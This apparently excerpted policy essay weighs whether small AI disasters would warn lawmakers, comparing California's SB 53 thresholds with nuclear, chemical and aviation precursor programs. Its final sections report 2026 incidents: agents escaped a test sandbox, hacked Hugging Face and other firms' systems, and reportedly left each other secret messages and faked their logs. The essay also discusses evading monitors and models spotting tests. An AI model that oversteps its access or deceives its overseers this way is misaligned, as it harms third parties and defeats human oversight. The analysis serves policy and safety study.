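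These calculations combine answers from different people to different questions, and other surveys would produce different rates. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance each of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organizations and governments took no extra precautions. Those figures are hard to compare with the much lower 1 percent in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, because the MIT experts could count $100 billion in losses or a collapse of democratic norms as a catastrophe, as well as a million deaths. The MIT figures are also means, which a few very high answers can raise, and they can't be used to estimate whether a disaster that kills 50 people would come before one that kills a million.

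A more practical problem is that the statutes may not cover the kinds of accident forecasters expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They named transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. SB 53 covers only some of these. A software error that shut down a water plant might fall outside it because no weapon, crime or escape from anyone's control was involved. The law also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, which could exclude much military use. A small disaster may well come first and fall outside the law, even if it kills several hundred people.

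### Whether people would act on a warning

So far the formula assumes that people heed the first precursor. If each precursor instead has an independent 50 percent chance of producing an effective response, the rate of useful precursors halves to 0.1 a year, and the chance of a usable warning falls from 72 to 60 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, the chance of a usable warning falls to 26 percent. If societies that ignore the first warning also ignore the rest, later precursors add nothing, and that 26 percent drops to about 7 percent.

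Natural disasters provide some evidence on how much governments learn. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the disasters that struck 85 countries from 2007 to 2011 with how much those countries' policies for reducing disaster risk had changed by 2011–2015. Of the 85 countries, 63 reported some progress, but countries with more frequent or more severe disasters did not improve their policies more. If anything, they improved slightly less.

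That result is evidence against expecting disasters to bring reform. Deaths and economic losses did not predict reform either, which weakens the idea that a bigger disaster would prompt more reform than a small one. However, governments graded their own policies on a scale from 1 to 5, and the period was short. A first mass-casualty accident caused by AI might also change more minds than floods and storms do, because it would be less familiar.

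The COVID-19 pandemic was sudden and global, and it caused roughly 15 to 35 million excess deaths. For a disaster of that size, governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, plan vaccine distribution, monitor wastewater for new diseases or install ultraviolet air treatment in buildings. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.

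Japan banned sarin a month after the Tokyo subway attack, which shows that governments can sometimes act quickly. The attackers used one identifiable substance, almost nobody had a legitimate reason to own it, and a ban cost little. But restraining AI would cost a great deal, and the people who profit from AI would resist.

In August 2026, researchers who want governments to halt frontier AI development set out eight conditions for a successful warning shot. The event must be likely, come early enough for prevention, make a strong emotional impression, happen suddenly, and be surprising enough to change people's minds. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a suitable policy ready. The researchers assessed several possible disasters against all but the last condition.

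| Event | What would help it change policy | What would get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | It would be sudden, frightening and unexpected | Investigators might never establish AI's role, governments would want AI for the medical response, and the emergency could use up the time for prevention |
| Military use of AI | Footage of an armed robot confronting a person is hard to ignore | Much of the use is secret, the public gets used to each new step, and an army that sees an advantage will want more AI |
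| AI-assisted cyberattack on infrastructure | It is likely, people feel it in daily life, and investigators can often detect AI's role | People already expect such attacks, and governments may respond by buying AI for defense |

Their cyberattack examples show that physical damage is a poor predictor of public reaction. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers lined up for gas, and the White House got involved. Neither attack would come close to a threshold of 50 serious injuries.

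The researchers concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, so nobody should wait for one. This conclusion is reasonable, but they counted a response as adequate only if it was strong enough to restrain AI development itself. A pandemic that led to excellent disease monitoring but no limits on AI would therefore count as a failure. A state legislator who wanted better tests and faster reports might be satisfied with a weaker response.

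Other safety advocates worry that people will not recognize a warning. They imagine an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients in different hospitals. The first hospital blames a power failure, another blames a bad software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the common cause, much of the public has moved on. A disaster like this would help only if people already understood what it might mean. That requirement conflicts somewhat with the need for surprise, because someone who has heard for years that AI could kill patients may understand the event better but may also dismiss it as more of the same.

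*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that the public and most institutions have not absorbed the evidence of AI risk they already have, and that policymakers are not planning for what technology companies' own leaders predict.

Harmless failures can make people less careful. When a Microsoft chatbot threatened users in 2023, many people joked and made songs about it, partly because it could not carry out its threats, and the company adjusted the software. Early attempts at deception will often look just as clumsy. If nothing bad follows, people can conclude either that the danger was close or that the safeguards work, and companies have a financial reason to prefer the second conclusion. People can disagree in the same way about the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War. Each ignored warning makes the next one easier to ignore, which is how the 26 percent in the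 earlier calculation could fall toward 7 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week exercise in 2023 with 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12 percent. The participants had looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. One of the best was whether outside evaluators would discover that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap, on average.

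The project also asked participants how a warning shot by 2030 would affect their risk estimates. The worried group's median estimate was 32 percent if a warning shot happened and 22 percent if it didn't. The skeptics' median was 0.25 percent with a warning shot and 0.10 percent without one. A successful self-copying test would raise the skeptics' estimate to 1 percent, so they expected to learn more from that test than from the warning shot.

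A warning shot can raise participants' estimates of catastrophe even if warnings lead to precautions, because they were judging a world with a warning shot, which is probably one where AI is harder to control. The survey cannot separate this effect from any benefit of a better response. A question about two deadly AI disasters, the second worse than the first, came in two versions. The worried group's estimate rose to 37 percent in one and fell to 17 percent in the other, but there were too few participants to give either number much weight.

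Safety advocates have suggested several events that might persuade policymakers to act, none of which would have to injure anyone. Some think catching a model copying itself out of a company's servers would be enough. Others suggest arranging demonstrations for officials who have agreed beforehand on what result would make them act. One researcher's example was an AI taking control of a data center, though that might happen too late to be useful.

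### Competitors who see the danger and keep going

Even governments and companies that understand a warning may continue if they think a rival will. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets this out as a game between two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do most human work. Deploying too early may cause a global ruin that costs each player D. But a player that holds back suffers the same ruin if its rival deploys an unsafe system. D therefore appears on both sides when a player compares going first with waiting, and it cancels out. Each player will deploy once the AI is worth more than

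I / ((1 − 2S)π)

where I is the cost of the investment, S is the share of the market left for whoever comes second, and π is the probability that the AI is safe.

The formula suggests that the effect of a warning shot depends on what the players learn from it. If both learned from an accident only that ruin would be worse than they had thought, neither would slow down. If both learned that their own systems were half as likely to be safe as they had thought, each would wait until the AI was worth twice as much. If each decided that only its rival was careless, a larger D would make it hurry to act before that rival. People in one country could easily interpret a fatal accident in the other's laboratory that way.

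The game is very simple, with two players, no regulator, and nearly everything going to the winner. But it shows that to slow a race, a law would have to penalize whoever deploys unsafely and not the one who waits. SB 53's penalties do this, but they are capped at $1 million per violation, while *Strategic Preemption* notes that training a leading model often costs more than $100 million.

### Acting without a disaster

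Some safety advocates think the debate gives disasters too much importance. In their view, concern about AI has grown for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026, helped by public statements and by incidents that killed nobody, such as the Hugging Face breach. Job losses could also turn voters against AI. Politicians also have a personal reason to act that they lack with most disasters, because an AI that killed everyone would kill them too.

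Their main historical example is nuclear weapons, which governments did take seriously before anyone had exploded one. But the first governments to understand the danger responded by building the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed disarmament only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and failed to agree on it. The example shows that leaders can grasp a new danger from theory alone, but it offers much less support for the idea that they will then hold back.

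More recent evidence is somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that three of the worried participants in the 2023 exercise lowered their estimates because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, without any deaths having prompted them to. In the institute's 2026 survey, experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25 percent chance by 2028. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. That order would not have counted toward the forecast, because the models were already out, but it shows that a government can intervene quickly before an AI disaster has killed 50 people.

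### Whether the statutes supply a ready response

After a disaster, legislators will briefly pass measures they would normally reject, and they tend to use whatever is already drafted. This is why the August 2026 list of conditions includes having a policy available. California has had one in force since January 2026, which would partly meet that condition. The state has an office that receives reports, a set of legal definitions, and published safety frameworks for judging a company's conduct. Legislators could amend these faster than they could create them. That would shorten the lag, L in the formula, and cutting it from five years to two adds about 10 percentage points with the original inputs.

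The statute could also help assign blame. In the hospital example, a developer that discovered its model's part in the deaths would have at most 15 days to tell the state, which might end the confusion before the public lost interest. But this depends on the developer finding out, and LaRoche observed that the state laws do not say what evidence a company must keep.

For people who want AI development to stop, SB 53 provides much too weak a response because it gives California no power to halt a training run or keep a dangerous model off the market. After an accident that killed 60 people, the easiest amendments would be shorter deadlines, larger fines and a wider list of reportable incidents. Those could be worthwhile, but they would do little about an AI that gave no warning before it acted, and they might let politicians say that they had dealt with the problem. But if a disaster happened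 despite the disclosure rules, advocates of stronger measures could point out that the state had already tried the mild ones. We can't yet know which reaction would prevail.

The choice of 50 as the threshold has only a small effect here. An office set up under a threshold of 1,000 would have seen fewer company assessments of medium-sized accidents, so its staff might be slower to understand the first such accident.

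## How nuclear, chemical and aviation safety track precursors

Reactors, chemical plants and airliners can kill hundreds or thousands of people at once but rarely do, so regulators have spent decades trying to learn from smaller events. To find precursors, they mostly look at measures such as how much of a dangerous substance escaped or how many safeguards still worked when the event ended. They also count deaths and injuries, often to decide who pays or who investigates.

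### A meltdown that was not "extraordinary"

US nuclear law has had its own definition of a very bad accident since the 1960s. The Price-Anderson Act provides money to compensate people harmed by a nuclear accident, but they may first have to prove in court that the plant's owner was negligent. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", victims no longer have to prove negligence, but they must still prove their losses and that the accident caused them.

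The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* sets two tests, and an accident must pass both:

- **Radiation.** A substantial amount must reach people or land outside the plant. A dose above 20 rem to a person's whole body is enough (Americans receive about 0.6 rem in an average year), even if nobody was actually standing where the dose would have been that high.
- **Damage.** Five or more people outside the plant must die or enter hospital within 30 days with clinical signs of injury. Alternatively, one person must lose at least $2.5 million, or everyone together at least $5 million, or 50 or more people at least $5,000 each with a total of at least $1 million.

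The casualty figure is about a tenth of SB 53's, and the $5 million figure is 1/200 of SB 53's $1 billion. The NRC has not changed the dollar amounts since 1968, so inflation has made that part of the test much easier to meet.

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water and part of its core melted. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. The commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. But the containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material, and little radiation reached the public.

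A year later the NRC ruled that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Its decision, *In the Matter of Whether the Accident at the Three Mile Island* (1980), put the highest dose to any real person outside the plant at about 0.075 rem, less than a two-hundredth of the 20 rem required. NRC staff also estimated the dose to a hypothetical person who was always at the most radioactive spot during the accident, and that too fell well short. The NRC accepted that the accident was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance", but failing the radiation test was enough to decide the ruling.

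The NRC made no finding on damage at Three Mile Island. It had written its rules on the assumption that an accident could hardly do substantial damage without releasing substantial radiation, but much of the cost of this accident came from evacuation and fear. By the time of the NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000), victims had received more than $70 million, mostly for evacuation, and nobody had reported a death or injury due to the accident. The accident would therefore not have met a threshold of one casualty, but it might have met a threshold of $5 million in damage, depending on which losses counted.

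SB 53's threshold of $1 billion might catch an accident like Three Mile Island today, even if nobody were hurt. The Kemeny Commission published an estimate of $249 million to $503 million for repairing the plant, which is more than $1 billion in today's money. For accidents that wreck expensive equipment, a statute's property threshold may matter much more than its casualty threshold. A property threshold would be less useful for AI precursors, because a model that escapes its developer's control may not damage any property.

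The campaign group Public Citizen petitioned the NRC in 1979 to change the criteria. In 1985 the agency proposed several options, two of which would have lowered the whole-body dose threshold to 5 rem, but in 2000 it dropped them all. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) criticized both the delay and the decision. Legislators who expect to correct a threshold after the first bad accident may therefore have to wait many years to do so.

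The NRC wrote these criteria to sort lawsuits, so their failure to identify precursors is not a flaw. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they are not to be treated as safety limits. The ruling affected how victims could sue, but it did not stop people from learning from the accident. Although Three Mile Island never met the legal definition, it led to a presidential inquiry, a new industry body for sharing safety lessons and a new NRC program for finding precursors. Legal labels matter little for learning from accidents that everyone can see, but labels and reporting rules matter more for events that outsiders would otherwise never hear about.

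### Scoring events by how close they came

In 1978 a review group advised the NRC to study precursors as they appeared. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, and published the program's first major report in 1982.

The program ranks events by the conditional probability of damage to the reactor core. Analysts estimate how likely it was, given what went wrong, that the remaining safeguards would also fail and allow that damage. The ranking does not depend on how many people were hurt.

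Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply and has two emergency generators. Each fails to start one time in 50, and if both fail, operators have a one in ten chance of not restoring power in time. If the failures are independent, the probability of core damage is

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/25,000

If one generator is already out for maintenance, it becomes

1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500

These inputs are invented, but they illustrate a real pattern. In both cases the lights might flicker and nobody would be hurt, yet the second event was 50 times more likely to lead to disaster. The NRC's models also account for common causes of failure, such as a flood that disables both generators, which make the true risk higher than the product of the separate failure probabilities.

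When a safeguard was broken but no event exposed it, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If a broken pump raises the yearly probability from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 and stays broken for six months, it adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* counts an event as a precursor at a core damage probability of one in a million, an "important" precursor at one in 10,000 and a "significant" one at one in 1,000. The agency reports significant precursors to Congress. The minimum can be higher for events that disturb a running reactor, so that routine shutdowns aren't counted.

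Oddly, that exception can exclude an event that scores higher than one that counts as a precursor. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford plant in Louisiana and took 41 minutes to put out. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the fire a score of 6 in a million, which was too low to count because that plant's minimum was 18 in a million. A relief valve at the South Texas plant that had been inoperable for a year did count, with a preliminary score of only 3 in a million. Like any legal threshold, these cutoffs are partly a matter of convention.

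A low cutoff has not overwhelmed the staff. US plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and a first screening against a list of technical conditions removed 141. Analysts studied the other 24 and found nine precursors. They added a tenth from an inspection finding at a plant that had filed no event report, which suggests a regulator should not rely entirely on companies' reports.

Several of the highest scores belong to events that few people outside the industry remember. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists these among its significant precursors, none of which damaged a reactor core:

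| Date | Plant | What happened | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1 | An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that knocked out the emergency cooling systems | 4 in 10 |
| September 1977 | Davis-Besse | A relief valve stuck open | 1 in 1,000 |
| March 1978 | Rancho Seco | Instruments lost power and misled operators, who were slow to restore cooling water | 3 in 10 |
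| April 1978 | Three Mile Island 2 | Steam relief valves closed late after a shutdown, and the reactor cooled too fast | 6 in 1,000 |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | Inspectors found damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, along with other faults | 6 in 1,000 |

The scores also give a rough estimate of how often core damage should occur. The scores for significant precursors from 1973 until just before the Three Mile Island accident add up to about 0.9. That implies about one core-damage accident on average, and US plants had one. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, because the NRC assigned the scores after the accident and two events, at Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, account for 0.7 of the total.

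The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. The least serious precursors may therefore be more useful for spotting recurring faults, such as unreliable generators, than for measuring total risk.

### A warning that reached the regulator and stopped there

The September 1977 event at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, is the best-known nuclear precursor because the same thing happened at Three Mile Island 18 months later. Both plants had reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse at the time, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly as the later accident did.

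The steam generators lost their water supply, so the reactor's cooling water heated up and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure but stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. The gauge that operators relied on showed a rising water level even as the pressure fell. Because the system seemed to have plenty of water, the operators interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about 20 minutes they closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and there were no serious consequences.

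The Kemeny Commission found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had investigated the event. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that at full power the same event might well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake, and an engineer at another utility sent a similar analysis to both organizations. Neither organization passed the warning on to the utilities that ran the plants.

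At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the gauge misled the operators in the same way. They cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

The regulator already knew about the Davis-Besse event, so a better reporting trigger would not have solved this problem. Ranking precursors by score might not have solved it either, because 11 of the 15 significant precursors that the NRC lists from 1977 and 1978 have higher scores than the Davis-Besse event. The most useful information was a description of how operators had misread a gauge, and the people who needed it worked at other plants.

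California's law could fail at the same point. Under SB 53, the state will publish an anonymized, aggregated report on critical safety incidents each year from 2027. Other developers would learn roughly how many incidents had occurred, but perhaps not how a particular safeguard had failed. The NRC's program sends each detailed analysis to the plant concerned, gives it 30 days to comment, and then publishes the result. AI companies would have a stronger case for secrecy than nuclear plants, since a full account of how a model got around its controls could help someone do it again. The state could still share that account privately with other developers.

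The Kemeny Commission's inquiry into Three Mile Island also gives some support to low thresholds in planning. Before the accident, regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which seemed the worst thing that could happen. The commission noted that a major government risk study had already shown that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. A law that made AI companies plan only for extinction could similarly lead them to neglect more ordinary failures that end just as badly.

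### Chemical leaks and near-collisions

Europe's rules for chemical plants take their name from Seveso, an Italian town where a factory released a cloud of toxic dioxin in 1976. The release made people ill and killed many animals but caused no immediate human deaths. The current version, the Seveso III Directive of 2012, requires governments to notify the European Commission of an accident at a covered site if any one of a long list of conditions is met. The conditions include:

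- one death;
- six people inside the site, or one person outside it, in hospital for at least 24 hours;
- at least €2 million of property damage inside the site, or €500,000 outside it;
- an evacuation of more than two hours, if the number of people multiplied by the hours reaches 500;
- a fire, explosion or leak involving at least 5 percent of the quantity that puts a site under the directive's strictest rules.

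The last condition does not require any harm. For chlorine the relevant quantity is 25 tonnes, so a leak of 1.25 tonnes must be reported even if the wind carries it out to sea. The amount released shows how badly containment failed, while casualties also depend on the weather and on who was nearby.

Under the directive, governments should also report accidents and near misses that fall below all the numerical thresholds but are of special technical interest. These reports go into eMARS, the European Commission's database of major accidents, which records the substances involved, the sequence of events, the causes, the emergency response and the lessons learned. Such a clause lets experts report important events that the law's drafters did not foresee, but it depends on officials choosing to use it.

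Aviation regulators have gone further in separating danger from harm. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, defines an "accident" as an event involving a death, a serious injury, major damage to the aircraft or a missing aircraft. A "serious incident" is one in which an accident was highly probable, such as when two airliners have to swerve to avoid a collision. An "incident" is any other event that affects or could affect safety. Under these rules, an accident and a serious incident differ only in their result. Governments investigate both, so an airline that narrowly avoids an accident still faces an inquiry.

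US rules also list events that an operator must report immediately, including a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls and a pilot too ill to fly. The operator doesn't have to estimate the probability of a crash before reporting, whereas SB 53's deception clause requires that kind of judgment.

Many near misses are known only to the people who made the mistake. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn crews at other airlines.

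The crash helped lead to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The reports are good for showing that a problem can occur but are a poor measure of how often it does, because reporting is voluntary.

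An AI equivalent would collect reports from engineers who had accidentally given an agent too much access or ignored a warning from a monitoring system. SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger their employer has created, but it offers much less protection to an engineer who reports a near miss caused by their own mistake.

### When fewer injuries mean nothing

The idea that many small accidents accompany each large one has a long history in workplace safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published an estimate that for every accident with a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 similar ones with no injuries. Safety managers often drew this as a pyramid and concluded that removing the small accidents at the bottom would eliminate the large one at the top.

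Heinrich's ratio usefully encouraged companies to investigate harmless accidents. But his original records have not survived, so nobody can check the figures, and the ratio makes sense only for accidents with similar causes. Slipping on a wet floor can cause a bruise or a broken skull, so drying the floor prevents both, but it does not prevent an explosion.

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery showed how misleading the pyramid could be. On March 23, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. BP then appointed an independent panel under former secretary of state James Baker, which reported in January 2007.

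The Baker panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns keeping dangerous materials contained and under control. BP tracked injury rates closely, and they accurately showed that personal safety was improving. The panel found that the company had mistaken this improvement for evidence that process safety at its refineries was acceptable.

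This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use small AI disasters to track the risk of the largest one. Better software testing might reduce deaths from faulty medical or industrial AI systems while models became harder to control and the danger of a takeover rose. A state office that judged its success by the number of incidents with casualties could then become more confident as that danger grew.

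Small events can still be useful warnings. The vent stack involved in the Texas City explosion had released flammable vapor before, and those releases were much better precursors of the explosion than minor injuries were. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard under which companies track leaks of dangerous material, activations of safety systems, and lapses in maintenance and training. The AI equivalents might be an agent gaining unauthorized access, a model evading a shutdown command, and someone switching off a monitor.

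### What an AI regulator could copy

A nuclear analyst can calculate a conditional probability because engineers largely agree on how a reactor melts. They know how much heat the fuel produces, which pumps can remove it and roughly how often each pump fails, and they agree on what counts as core damage. AI researchers have no comparable account of how a model's deception or escape would lead to extinction. Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and note that evaluating models is not yet a rigorous science. If a regulator scored an AI incident at one in 1,000 today, the figure would mostly reflect the analyst's opinion.

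AI safeguards may also be less independent than mechanical ones. Unlike a valve or pump, an AI agent might hide its faults from an inspector and persuade another agent to stop working. If a company uses copies of the same model to monitor each other, the copies may share the same fault. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, as in the generator example, could then greatly understate the risk.

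Even after more than 40 years, the nuclear risk models still leave out a lot. The NRC acknowledges that most of them do not include fires or floods inside the plant, although the highest-scoring event on its list was a fire. Analysts have to judge those risks separately. The program also excludes security-related reports, so it offers no method for scoring events such as the theft of an AI model's weights or a terrorist's failed attempt to get help with a pathogen.

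Nuclear plants also change slowly and resemble one another, so a fault found at one can help operators of the others for decades. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a weakness in one model may disappear in the next or return in a different form. But AI incidents are easier to study in one respect, because they can be rerun under different conditions. Investigators can't repeat a near miss at a reactor to see what would have happened if a second pump had failed. An AI developer with good records could place a model in a reconstruction of an incident thousands of times, remove one safeguard and count how often the outcome gets worse. Models can often detect when they are being tested, so the result would be a rough lower estimate, but it would still be better evidence of the danger than the absence of casualties.

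A state could adopt other practices without an accident model. It could list specific technical events that developers must report whether or not anyone is hurt, as aviation and chemical regulators do and as some people now propose for AI. It could also let experts add unusual cases, protect people who report their own mistakes, share the lessons with every developer, and keep the analysts separate from the officials who approve or penalize companies. The NRC requires its precursor program to stay independent of licensing. Its analysts can count an event as a precursor even if the plant did nothing wrong, so companies have less reason to dispute the findings.

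None of these practices depends on whether California sets its severity threshold at 50 people or 5,000. But to make developers report a list of technical events regardless of harm, California would have to drop the injury requirement from several of SB 53's reporting triggers.

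## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about the thresholds

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers without any human telling them to. Over the next few weeks, OpenAI and two of its competitors disclosed similar cases. These incidents were the first real test of whether the law would alert the state to precursors, and the state learned about them from the companies' public announcements.

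### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking and relied on a test environment to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got onto the internet anyway, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and searched its servers for them. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The others ran on a more capable research model that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release.

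The attack involved 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a count cited in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a hearing background paper by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

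OpenAI took longer to work out what had happened. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 prompted an investigation, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and the company announced its role on July 21. But one of its teams had seen agents get forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that was.

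### Four kinds of incident, none a clear fit

Later in July, Arnold and Llerena compared the breach with SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Three of the four categories require actual harm.

The category for stolen or altered model weights requires a death or bodily injury. Nobody was killed or injured, so the category doesn't apply, however much of OpenAI's own network the agents reached.

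The agents carried out a cyberattack with no human supervision and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of a materialized catastrophic risk. But the harm was far too small to qualify. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial loss as limited, and the threshold is $1 billion.

A loss of control must also cause a death or bodily injury to be reportable, but a single one is enough. If the agents had disrupted a clinic and one patient had been hurt as a result, OpenAI would very likely have had to report it.

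That leaves the clause on deceiving the developer, which requires no harm but has several conditions, all of which an incident must meet:

- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena thought this was uncertain, because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence became stronger in late August, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation. Mission Local's summary says the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs.
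- **This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is too broad. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, and nobody designed it to make agents deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. KQED also describes a better example of an excluded test: a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off computer system, and the model succeeded.
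- **The behavior demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because a breach with no injuries and modest losses is a long way from a disaster with more than 50 casualties.

The last condition is more arguable than it was in July. On August 26 OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents could now take dangerous actions without human direction. The state's lawyers could cite that statement against the company. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that a general danger from capable agents is different from a material risk of 51 casualties, and nobody knows which side a court would favor.

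The state did not take up the argument. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript published by CalMatters. In September, after METR's findings came out, a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this incident should not be reportable.

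The hearing also showed how easily people confuse the severity threshold with the reporting triggers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said that a loss of control would count only if it could foreseeably lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. In fact, one injury is enough. The deception clause was the only one that could have applied, but neither she nor Snow mentioned it when they later went through the law's requirements, and the committee's background paper left it out too.

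European law would probably have given a similar result. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report a "serious incident", which means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez, Harré and colleagues point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that all four categories require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. The Hugging Face breach might qualify under that exception if the agents obtained people's personal data. Arnold and Llerena expect the European AI Office to receive information under the Act that would be useful to American officials, and the Act allows the EU to share it with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

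### Other cases from the same summer

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, told the August hearing that staff had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. Claude reached those systems without breaking out of the test environment, which an outside contractor had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The instructions told Claude that it had no connection, and the organizations had names very similar to those of the test's fictional targets.

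These cases fit SB 53's deception clause even less well than the OpenAI case does, because a model that uses a connection someone left open has hardly deceived its developer. Guru added that one of the models was not a frontier model. SB 53 applies only to frontier models, so that case might have fallen outside the law even if people had died.

Snow told the hearing that Meta's AI systems had also gained unauthorized access to a real business. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

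On July 28, OpenAI reported that its own review had found smaller cases. Its agents had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and into a few more accounts during other tests. By then, OpenAI had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach.

All of these events are precursors, because in each one an agent acted outside the limits its developer had set and reached someone else's computers. A more capable agent, or one with a more dangerous target, could do the same with much worse results. The events are weaker evidence about a deliberate AI takeover, since the OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test and Claude apparently thought it was still taking one.

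### How lawmakers and OpenAI responded

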